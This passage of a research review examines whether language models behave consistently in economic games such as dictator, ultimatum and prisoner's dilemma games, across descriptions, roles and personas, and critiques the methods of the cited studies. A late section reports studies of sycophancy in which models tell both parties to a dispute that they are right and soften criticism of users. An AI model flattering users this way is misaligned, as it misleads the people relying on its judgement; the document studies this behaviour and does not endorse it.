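3. Take a description that played no part in step 2, and fit the same kind of regression to 70% of the choices made under it.
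4. Use both rules to predict the other 30% of the choices made under that description.
5. Measure how far apart the two sets of predictions are.

If the description makes no difference, the two rules should be the same apart from sampling error. For the last step, Dong and colleagues sort the predictions into 20 bins and calculate the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|

Here, a is the choice the model made and b is the bin of the predicted choice. P(a, b) is the share of cases with that combination when the predictions come from the borrowed rule, and Q(a, b) is the share when they come from the rule fitted to the description itself. The sum is over all combinations of a and b. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

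The mean distance for the four models tested in all seven games was 0.349. It ranged from 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B, and the larger Llama model (0.328) did no better than the smaller one. The games differed much more:

| Game | Mean distance | Change with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Two-by-two games | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
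| Public goods | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The last column compares prompts that asked for a chain of thought (reasoning written before the answer) with prompts that asked for the answer alone. The chain of thought lowered the mean distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but nearly all of this came from the two-by-two games, and the average fall in the other six games was about 0.01. In the ultimatum game, reasoning made choices depend more on the description for at least three of the four models. The distance rose by 0.206 for GPT-4.1-nano and by 0.154 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-8B became much more consistent in the two-by-two games but less consistent in the trust game.

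DeepSeek-R1 had low distances of 0.049 for both lotteries and two-by-two games and 0.129 for the beauty contest. Each was close to the best result from the other models when they used a chain of thought. However, the other models also had their lowest distances in these three games. Dong and colleagues did not run DeepSeek-R1 on the dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games, so its results can't show whether stronger reasoning makes a model's generosity or cooperation more stable.

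### How large is a distance of 0.349?

If an evaluator scores each pair of predicted and actual choices from 0 to 1, by any standard, her average score can differ by at most 0.349 depending on which of the two rules made the predictions. For most standards, the difference will be smaller. The figure does not mean that a new description changes about a third of the choices.

The distance also depends on how many answers a game allows. Suppose a dictator always gives half, one rule predicts this perfectly, and the other always predicts $20 too much. With endowments from $250 to $2,000, the predictions run from $125 to $1,020, so each of the 20 bins is about $45 wide. An error of $20 moves about 45% of the cases into the next bin. Dong and colleagues bin the predictions but leave the actual choices as exact dollar amounts, and few cases share an amount such as $437. When a case moves to the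 next bin, usually no case with the same amount takes its place, so the distance is about 0.45.

If the predictions are the same but every actual choice is the letter A, the cases that move into a bin replace the ones that move out, except at the two ends of the range. The distance then falls to about 0.02, even though the two rules disagree by the same amount in both examples.

This may explain part of the contrast between games. The lottery and two-by-two games allow two answers, the beauty contest allows at most 51, and the four games with distances above 0.46 allow between 251 and 200,001. Dong and colleagues suggest instead that descriptions matter most in games that bring to mind fairness, cooperation or trust. These are also the games with the most possible answers, so the ranking can't separate the two explanations. But the number of answers can't explain all of the contrast. Without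 a chain of thought, the two-by-two games had a distance of about 0.33, even though they allow the same number of answers as the lotteries.

The choice of 20 bins matters too, since narrower bins would make small disagreements count for more. Dong and colleagues report no results for other numbers of bins. When they replaced the linear regression with more flexible rules, the mean distance rose to as much as 0.611. They take this as a sign that flexible rules detect more of the differences between descriptions. But flexible rules also vary more from one sample to the next, which would raise the distance even if the description made no difference. Separating the two explanations would require comparing two rules fitted to separate samples from the same description.

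The effect of the description looks much smaller in two other results from Dong and colleagues' appendices. The borrowed rule's typical prediction error was only about 3% larger than that of the rule fitted to the description itself, and about 1% larger with a chain of thought. Using the description as well as the payoffs to predict choices raised the share of variance explained by 0.076 without a chain of thought and by 0.034 with one.

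These figures probably understate the effect of the description, just as the distance probably overstates it. The stakes in the ultimatum game ran from $50,000 to $200,000. A model that always offers 40% would offer between $20,000 and $80,000, so the size of the stake accounts for most of the variation in dollars. A description that raised the offer to 45% would add only $2,500 to $10,000. Knowing the description would then hardly improve the predictions, but the difference would matter to a researcher who studies fairness. The variance test also accounts only for changes in the average choice under each description, not for changes in how strongly the model responds to the payoffs.

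The evidence is clearest for the two-by-two games, where all the measures agree. Knowing the description raised the explained variance by 0.184 without a chain of thought and by 0.017 with one. The distance also fell by about 80% with a chain of thought. The size of the effect remains uncertain for the dictator and trust games. The average share given under each description, and how much it varies across the 40 descriptions, would be easier to interpret than any of these measures.

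### With and without a story

Researchers have also tested models on the same games with the story removed. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 scenarios about dangers such as arms races and election manipulation, each built on one of six two-by-two games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which limiting the weapons counts as cooperation.

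Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Each model answered for both players, and the researchers recorded how often the two answers together produced the highest total payoff. Each scenario had three versions: the story without numbers, the story with numerical payoffs, and the payoffs alone, with options labelled "Action A" and "Action B".

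Adding payoffs to the story made the models somewhat less cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the rate of best joint outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 points. Most of this drop came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, whose rates fell by 15 to 30 points. The rates for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast rose.

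Removing the story had a far larger effect, but only in some games. The table shows how often seven of the models reached the best joint outcome with the story and with the payoffs alone.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% → 0% | 92% → 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% → 8% | 87% → 82% |
| GPT-4o | 79% → 29% | 88% → 92% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
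| GPT-5.2 | 59% → 0% | 91% → 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% → 0% | 91% → 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% → 0% | 54% → 92% |

Chance variation can't explain changes of this size. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of the stories, 92% of the answers matched the most common answer for the same scenario.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results show why testing only one kind of change can mislead. Its choices hardly changed when numbers were added beside the story, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have called it robust. But when the story was removed, it went from cooperating in three quarters of the prisoner's dilemmas to cooperating in none.

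Behaviour in Chicken was much steadier, perhaps because both caution and concern for others favour cooperation there. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a cautious player has a selfish reason to cooperate with or without a story. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only reason to cooperate is concern for the other player or for someone outside the game.

Concern for outsiders also means that the story and the bare payoffs are not strictly equivalent. An arms race endangers civilians, and the story mentions accidental attacks and moral costs, while the bare version contains only numbers for two players. A model that limits weapons in the story but picks the higher number in the table may care about the same things both times. Comparing the story alone with the story plus payoffs is cleaner because both versions involve civilians, but the story alone gives no numbers, so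 a model has to judge how much better one outcome is than another.

Writing scenarios that keep the intended structure is easier than it was for Chan and colleagues in 2023. Cobben and colleagues used a program to check the payoffs, and 99.7% had the right order for their game. They also asked two people to identify the game in 30 scenarios from the story alone, and the two agreed on 26.

### Dictators in disguise

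The models in these experiments mostly chose between cooperation and defection. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) instead studied how much money models give away in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They tested ten open-weight models: Gemma 3, OLMo 2, three Mistral models, three versions of Phi 4, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.

In their dictator game, unlike in the usual one, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps all the money. A dictator who cares only about money should therefore offer nothing.

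Cook and colleagues described the game in the first person, where the model divided money between itself and the user, and in the third person, where the model played "Player A". Another version asked the model to advise Player A. The shares below are calculated from their regression estimates for prompts that did not ask for an explanation.

| Model | Offer in first person | Offer in third person |
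|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |

Four of the ten models changed the amount they gave by three points or less. The two Mistral Small models gave over 20 points more in the third person, while Phi 4 and Llama 4 Maverick gave less, so the effect was not consistent across models. Switching person also changes the recipient, at least in the first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues print, where the money goes to the user instead of a fictional Player B. The Mistral Small models may have given less in the first person because the recipient was the user, rather than because of the grammar.

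Some of the models' explanations suggest that they may have offered near one half because they treated the game as the well-known ultimatum game. Cook and colleagues interpret these offers as a preference for fairness, but Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly on the grounds that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ordinary game, where a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, but in this game a refusal makes the dictator richer. Phi 4's offer is weak evidence of generosity because its explanation seems to fit the ordinary game and not the changed rule.

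Cook and colleagues also fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers. They swap the two Greek letters and report logarithms, so the values here are converted back to Fehr and Schmidt's notation. β (the aversion to being ahead) is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 always offered zero, so they could not fit the formula to its offers. The human averages they cite for α and β are both below 0.5, and they conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

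The exact values deserve little trust. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory β must be below 1, because a player with a higher β would burn his own money just to reduce his lead. A more serious problem is that the offers can't determine β. Cook and colleagues assume that the probability of offering a share s is proportional to exp(U(s)/λ), where λ measures how random the choices are. Fehr and Schmidt's U rises at the rate 2β − 1 until the split is equal, and then falls at the rate 1 + 2α. The predicted offers therefore depend on only two quantities,

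(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

and two quantities can't fix the values of three unknowns. For Mistral v0.3, the published estimates convert to β = 1.81, α = 1.66 and λ = 0.34. The values β = 1.16, α = 0.58 and λ = 0.17 predict practically the same offers. The data do support a β above 0.5 for the models that favour equal splits. But this only restates the fact that they favour equal splits, and it inherits the doubt about whether they understood the game.

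Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In the version they print, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price for the full $100,000. The trader's payoffs follow the same formula as the dictator's, and p is again the share given away.

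Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. Across the models, offers generally fell towards zero as the stories became more anonymous and less obviously about sharing a sum. Based on the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise worked partly because it led the models to rely less on their knowledge of the academic literature.

This shows that a description can remove most of a model's apparent generosity. It doesn't show how large the effect of a typical change of description would be, because Cook and colleagues arrived at these prompts through "substantial trial and error". The new description also changes the recipient from a player in a game to a financial institution, and few people think a trader owes a bank half of his position. A model could follow a stable principle and still share money with a person but refuse to subsidise a bank.

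In another experiment, the description affected to some extent how often models made a clear mistake. A model received unemployment benefit and had to accept or reject job offers, with the goal of earning as much as possible over its lifetime. Cook and colleagues also described this problem as the sale of a good and as the sale of a financial instrument. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which can never be worthwhile. Calling this a mistake doesn't depend on a theory of fairness, because the choice works against the goal stated in the prompt. Larger models tended to make this mistake less often.

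### Changes that made little difference

Some changes to the prompt had little effect. The amount of money did not meaningfully change the share that any of the ten models offered in the dictator game. Asking for an explanation moved the offers by about 6 points at most.

Cook and colleagues also gave seven of the models 60 invented personas, with details such as age, occupation and home town, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The persona explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for six of the models. Moving the persona description between the system prompt and the user message changed these six models' average offers by 3 points or less.

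Gemma 3 was the exception. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in its offers, and moving the description changed its average offer by more than 18 points. Without a persona, Gemma 3 had been the steadiest model, with offers of zero whether it was a player or an adviser. Like Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was stable under one change but not under another.

Choices also tended to change little when the selfish option was also the fair one. Cook and colleagues tested eight of the models on a "pie game", in which one player divides the money into two shares and the other chooses which share to take, so an equal split is both the fairest division and the safest for a selfish player. All eight models divided the money roughly equally, and switching between player and adviser or between first and third person changed the average by about 4 points at most.

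Cobben and colleagues included a similar check, a game in which the players' interests don't conflict. Nearly all the models found the best joint outcome almost every time, with or without the story. The one clear exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose rate fell from 100% with the story to 0% without it. A benchmark with many games of this kind would give most models a high average consistency score, even if they reversed their choices in every prisoner's dilemma.

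## Does a model apply the same standard of fairness in every role?

The same standard of fairness can require different answers from a proposer, a responder and an adviser because they face different decisions. An evaluator therefore has to work out what the standard requires in each role before calling a model inconsistent.

### Making an offer and accepting one

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested 17 fairly small open-weight models (1 to 20 billion parameters) in both roles of a €40 ultimatum game. As proposer, a model chose between splitting the money evenly and keeping €32 while offering the other player €8. As responder, it accepted or refused an offer of €8 from a player who wanted to keep €32.

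Most prompts also gave the model a persona with one of five levels of selfishness, based on research on the "Dark Factor of Personality", a measure of how readily people benefit themselves at others' expense. The level 1 persona rarely harms anyone and puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain. The level 5 persona pursues its own interests ruthlessly and might even enjoy other people's suffering. Each model played each role 1,000 times per level at each of two temperatures. The level 2 acceptance rate below is calculated from the overall average.

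| Level of selfishness | Offered an even split | Accepted €8 out of €40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

Fair offers fell from 91% to 17%, while acceptance averaged 80% and showed no steady trend. The persona explained 37% of the variation in proposers' choices but only 4% in responders' choices, which depended far more on which model was playing. Five models accepted every time and a version of Llama 2 accepted only 20% of the time, so few models were close to the 80% average.

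Ferraz and colleagues also counted words in the models' explanations of their choices. The share of explanations that mentioned "fairness" dropped from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5, with the same trend in both roles. They conclude that the persona changed how responders talked but not what motivated them.

However, accepting €8 is also the selfish choice, so a model that writes about personal gain and then accepts is acting consistently. A cooperative responder may also accept so that both players get paid. The persona descriptions didn't mention how to treat someone who makes an unfair offer. The drop at level 5 may also come from the description, since a player who enjoys others' suffering has a reason to give up €8 to cost the proposer €32. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training may counteract extremely selfish roles.

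Five of the models also played with more explicit personas. In the new descriptions, fair-minded responders felt compelled to react to unfair treatment even at a cost, while selfish ones regarded €8 as plainly better than €0. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. These models could therefore adapt their refusals to a persona, but the descriptions nearly dictated the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how a model applies a general trait to a new role.

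In the human study that Ferraz and colleagues use for comparison, 81% of proposers chose the even split, against 49% of the models' choices. The 49% is an equally weighted average across five personas that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that models are more selfish than people by default. Ferraz and colleagues also contradict themselves about the human responders, writing in some places that more selfish people accepted the €8 more often and in others that they accepted it less often. Their statistics support the second claim.

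In a smaller check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered the even split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted at every level.

### Generous and lenient at once

A model that offers half but accepts a fifth may seem to have a double standard. Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows that both choices can come from the same preferences. By their threshold, a responder who accepts €8 out of €40 has an α (aversion to being behind) of at most 1/3. A proposer who is sure that either offer will be accepted prefers the even split if

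20 ≥ 32 − 24β

which means that β (aversion to being ahead) is at least 0.5. Take a player with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6. As responder, she values the €8 at 8 − (0.2 × 24) = 3.2, so she accepts. As proposer, she values keeping €32 at 32 − (0.6 × 24) = 17.6, which is less than the 20 she gets from an even split, so she offers half.

Fehr and Schmidt's theory excludes this player because she minds an unfair advantage more than an unfair disadvantage (her β is larger than her α). That limit on β is an assumption about what people are like, and coherent choice doesn't require it. She is unlike most people, but her choices are consistent because she ranks every outcome on one scale and chooses the best one available in each role.

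For the same reason, one offer and one acceptance can rarely expose a contradiction. The acceptance depends on α and the offer mainly on β, so almost any combination is consistent with some pair of values for α and β. Even a purely selfish proposer prefers the even split to offering €8 if he thinks the other player is less than 62.5% likely to accept the €8, since 0.625 × 32 = 20. To find a contradiction, an evaluator has to measure the same preference twice, for example by asking for the lowest acceptable share of several different sums.

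Published values of α also need checking against the behaviour they are supposed to describe. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* gives α = 0.454 and β = 0.542 for Gemma-7B and notes that in people α is usually higher than β. It also reports that the model accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires 1 − 8α ≥ 0, so α can be at most 0.125. With an α of 0.454, the model would have refused offers below about 2.4 out of 10. Lowering α to 0.125 or less widens the gap between α and β, so the conclusion that Gemma-7B is both generous and lenient still holds if the estimate of β is sound.

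### Punishing as a victim and as a bystander

A responder who refuses €8 gives up that amount to take €32 away from the proposer, which economists call costly punishment. The punisher here is also the victim, but bystanders can punish too. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models and people watched one player divide 30 points with another. Each observer had 10 points and could give up 0 to 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

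Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more when the division was more unequal and less when punishment cost more. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high up to 20:10. The models also responded less to the cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to the cost more like people did.

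As victims, then, most models accept a fifth of the money, but as bystanders, models punish someone for taking 16 points out of 30. The preferences that explain generous offers and lenient acceptance don't explain this. When there are several other players, Fehr and Schmidt average the shortfalls and leads over all of them. For a bystander with 10 points, α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, a 16:14 division is worth

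10 − 0.2 × (6 + 4)/2 = 9

If she can punish for free, the divider ends up with 0, the recipient keeps 14 and she keeps 10. This is worth

10 − 0.2 × 4/2 − 0.6 × 10/2 = 6.6

so she leaves the divider alone. The formula also has trouble with the sudden jump. After a 15:15 division, leaving things alone is worth 9 and free punishment 6.5, almost the same as before. A bystander who treats 15:15 and 16:14 so differently is probably following a rule, such as "unequal divisions deserve punishment", and not weighing up who ends up with how much.

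The two studies used different models, so it is still uncertain whether any single model has this combination. The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate their emotions after seeing the division and before deciding. When they left this question out, both people and models punished less. The question had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than on people, so some of the models' severity came from the procedure. A fair test would put the same model in both roles, offer it punishment at the same price, and leave out the question about emotions.

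### Deciding for oneself and advising a user

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, compared how models played the ultimatum game for themselves with how they advised a user playing it. They tested six models: a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The sum to be divided was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. Each sum had four prompts, which varied whether the proposer was the model or a user it advised, and whether the responder was a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, having started with 100 runs and found that the answers varied little. None of the prompts assigned a persona.

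Switching from playing to advising changed Llama 3.3 70B's offers the most. With $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, its estimated offer was about 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a human. These estimates come from a regression that assumes advising has the same effect regardless of the responder or the sum. A regression without this assumption gives 92% and 7%. The table shows the second regression's estimates for a $10 game, with values below 0% set to 0% and values above 100% set to 100%.

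| Model | To an AI, for itself | To an AI, advising | To a person, for itself | To a person, advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 54% | 10% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 2% | 17% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 100% | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 7% | 100% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 70% | 78% | 70% |

Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly everything in some conditions and nearly nothing in others, but its average offer across all the prompts and sums was 44%, which is about what people offer. An evaluator who saw only this average might wrongly call the model human-like.

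The models differ in how they treat users. Gemma 3, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B recommended smaller offers than they made themselves. The DeepSeek model did so only when the responder was an AI, and Llama 3.2 3B recommended larger offers. Mistral 7B recommended more than it offered itself when the responder was an AI and less when the responder was a person. Its answers varied widely within each condition, so the estimates for it are less representative than those for most of the other models.

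The proportion offered also changed with the size of the sum, although in Fehr and Schmidt's theory it shouldn't. When the DeepSeek model played for itself, its estimated offer to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000, while its offer to a person stayed at half. The offer Gemma 3 advised a user to make to an AI rose from nothing at $10 to about 86% at $10,000.

### Was it good advice?

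A model has reasons to be more careful with a user's money than with its own. It can't spend $10, so it loses nothing by giving the money away, while a user would lose whatever the model gave away. Niszczota and Antoniou's survey also suggests that people apply slightly different norms to a model acting for someone than to a person doing the same. Llama 3.3 70B could be following a single principle, such as "be generous with what is yours and protect what belongs to others".

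This defence is weaker because the advice did not protect users from refusals. Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much each proposer would lose if people refused any offer below 25%. Users who followed the advice against a human responder would lose 100% of the achievable payoff with Gemma 3, 92% with GPT-5 mini and 83% with Llama 3.3 70B. The loss would be about 31% with the DeepSeek model, which recommended close to an even split. The 25% threshold is an assumption, but offers of 0% to 2% would be risky under most realistic thresholds.

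Araujo and Uhlig evaluated offers to an AI responder by assuming that it would demand what the same model demands in that role. The DeepSeek model advised users to offer an AI 10%, but as an AI responder facing a human proposer, it demanded about 27% of $10 and about 13% of $10,000. A copy of the model would therefore have refused the offers it recommended, leaving users with nothing. The advice didn't quite contradict the model's behaviour as a responder, because the prompt didn't identify the other AI as the same model, but it was a poor guide to that behaviour.

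The two kinds of proposer prompt also differ in wording, not only in whose money is at stake. When the model plays for itself, the prompt begins "You have $10 to distribute" and asks how much it proposes. The advice prompt begins with a request for help with "an economic problem" and asks how much the user should propose. That wording may make a model more likely to use the textbook solution for selfish players, which GPT-5 mini relied on in one of its explanations. Wording may therefore explain some of the drop from 92% to 20%.

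The responder prompts help a little to separate the effects of role and wording, because none of them mentions an economic problem. In response to these prompts, the model named the lowest share it would accept, or that the user should accept. For $10, switching from playing to advising changed Llama 3.3 70B's minimum by about 5 points at most, which fits the idea that the wording caused much of the change in its offers. But for $10,000 from another AI, its estimated minimum was about 53% for itself and close to zero for a user. The wording can't be the whole explanation unless the smaller differences between the responder prompts also had large effects.

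Another possible problem is that the prompts use "distribute" in two senses. The proposer has the whole sum "to distribute" between two players, but in the required answer format the word refers only to the responder's part. A model that confuses the two may write that it keeps $0 and distributes $10. Araujo and Uhlig think models make very high offers to avoid refusal, possibly because they were trained to be helpful, and the explanations support this for offers such as $9 out of $10. An offer of the full $10 is harder to explain this way, because the proposer gets nothing even if the responder accepts.

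### What the same models accepted

The smallest share of the money that each model would accept averaged 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, 12% for Gemma 3, 16% for the DeepSeek model, 36% for Llama 3.2 3B and 47% for Mistral 7B. All six offered more on average than the least they would accept, so the combination of generous offers and lenient acceptance also appears without personas. GPT-5 mini barely fits this pattern, because its average offer was only 8%.

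Some of Llama 3.3 70B's responses contradict Fehr and Schmidt's theory, in which a responder demands the same share of every sum and never refuses half, whatever the values of α and β. When the model played for itself against another AI, the estimated minimum share it would accept rose from about 2% of $10 to 19% of $100, 36% of $1,000 and 53% of $10,000. Considering cost alone would lead a responder to accept a smaller share as the sum grew, since refusing a third of $10,000 costs far more than refusing a third of $10. In the other three conditions, where at least one player was human, the model's minimum stayed between about 0% and 7% for every sum.

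The other player also mattered. Llama 3.2 3B demanded about half in three of the four conditions but accepted much less when it played for itself against an AI. Mistral 7B's average minimum stayed close to half in all four, although its individual answers varied widely. GPT-5 mini accepted almost any offer from any player. Its answers were the most consistent of the six, mainly because it applied the textbook solution in almost every case.

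### Telling both sides that they are right

Users also bring models disputes in which they are one of the parties. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Much of the evidence on disputes comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. This shows that the models disagree with Reddit users, but not that they apply different standards to different people, because they might be more lenient than Reddit users towards everyone.

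*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of what its creators call social sycophancy, tests for a double standard by presenting a dispute from both sides. It takes posts whose writers the forum judged not to be at fault and adds a version of each told by the other party. The model sees the two versions in separate conversations and decides each time whether the narrator is in the wrong. Across 11 models, the model cleared both narrators in 48% of cases.

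In one of these pairs, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out with her colleagues without making dinner. If a model tells the child that the anger was justified, it implies that the mother did something wrong. If it then tells the mother that she did nothing wrong, its two answers contradict each other.

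Approving both sides of a dispute is a contradiction, unlike making generous offers and being lenient about which offers to accept. The events and the question of who behaved badly are the same whoever asks. Under a consistent standard, whether strict or lenient, a mother's conduct can't be right when she asks about it and wrong when her child does.

One objection is that both people in a quarrel can be blameless, for example if a misunderstanding caused it. This is less likely in the disputes selected, because the forum had cleared one party and the other version takes the viewpoint of the party it blamed, although forum votes don't establish who was morally at fault. Another objection is that the new version may change the story. In the example, the child describes "drinks at a sports bar" and the mother describes a "much-needed night" out. A model shown only one account may reasonably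 give some weight to such details, so the contradiction is clearest in pairs where both versions report the same facts.

### Newer results

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test with four newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They put the same questions to each model through its API (the programming interface that developers and most researchers use) and through its consumer website. Models could answer only that the person was or was not in the wrong. The table shows how often each model answered that the person was not in the wrong in both stories of a pair.

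| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Little of this is due to chance. Klem and Peters asked every question three times on the websites, and 91% of the pairs got the same classification each time. The scores also don't depend on another model's judgement, because the answers show whether a model cleared both sides. For the benchmark's other measures, such as softened criticism, Klem and Peters used GPT-4o as a judge, and its ratings agreed only modestly with those of human raters.

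Through the API, three of the four models cleared both sides far less often than the 48% average in the original study. This may reflect progress, but Klem and Peters used their own sample of the stories, and four models are too few to establish a trend. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a course project that has not been peer reviewed, reports less of this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that reasoning helps. Klem and Peters turned reasoning off or kept it low wherever they could control it, so their results don't test that idea.

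The two-sided test also can't fully separate siding with the user from a response bias. Because the user tells the story in both versions, a model that always takes the user's side clears both sides in 100% of pairs, and so does a model that answers "not in the wrong" to every question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's high API score could come from either tendency. One way to tell them apart is to ask about a dispute that doesn't involve the user.

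Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, presented 200 forum posts to seven models in two ways. They first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator" of a post, using five differently worded requests and taking the majority verdict. They then sent the same text as a user's own message, without any request, so the facts were identical in both versions.

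When the models evaluated a narrator, they found fault in 58% to 94% of the posts. When the narrator became the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3%, with the other five models in between. The models rarely changed their verdicts in the other direction. Llama 3.3 70B criticised a user it had cleared as a narrator in only 4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

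For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect grew by 17 to 25 percentage points when the conversation or system prompt described the user's recent mood. Loneliness and distress tended to have the largest effects across the models. The facts of the dispute were the same, so the models' answers depended on how the user felt as well as what the user had done.

However, Li and colleagues changed both the user's role and whether the prompt asked for an evaluation. The narrator version asked for one, while the user version contained only the post. A model may leave out criticism that it would give if asked, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean the model's verdict changed. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of a contradiction than a pair of explicit verdicts, though the text of their posts is better controlled. A study could combine the strengths of both designs by using one fixed account of the facts,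 asking the same question each time, and changing only which party the user is.

Such verdicts can affect the dispute itself. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. If both parties to a quarrel consult a model that agrees with whoever is asking, each may be less willing to make peace.

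## Does it matter who moves first, or what is mentioned first?

"Order" can mean three things in a behavioural test. Order of moves determines who acts first in a game and what later players know. Order of presentation is the sequence in which the prompt lists players or options. History is whatever came before the choice, such as earlier rounds or another task in the same conversation.

A player who moves second often knows more, so it can be sensible for a model to play differently when it moves second than when it moves first. Reversing a list of options doesn't change the decision, so a model that then chooses differently is inconsistent. A partner's past moves can justify a different choice because they are evidence of what the partner will do next, but an unrelated task earlier in the conversation gives a model no reason to change its choice.

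### Winning more often from one position

In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 12 models play three strategy games against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3: a tower-defence game, a card battle and a turn-based fight. Each model bought units or skills within a budget, a simulator ran the fight, and the model could revise its plan for the next round. Every pair of models played in both orders.

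For most models, the win rate when moving first was within about 5 percentage points of the win rate when moving second. Gemini 2 Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, while Qwen-Max's was 16.7 points lower and GPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower.

Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error for these gaps, but a rough estimate is possible. They report 4,320 rounds in one place and 4,752 in another. The smaller total gives 360 rounds per model, or 180 in each position if the split was even. If the rounds were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points, and all three gaps would exceed it. But a model played several rounds in a row against the same opponent, revising the same plan. If all five rounds of a match always ended the same way, each position would have only 36 independent results. The margin would then be about 22 points, and none of the gaps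 would exceed it. The real margin is probably between these extremes. The largest gaps among 12 models are also likely to be partly due to chance.

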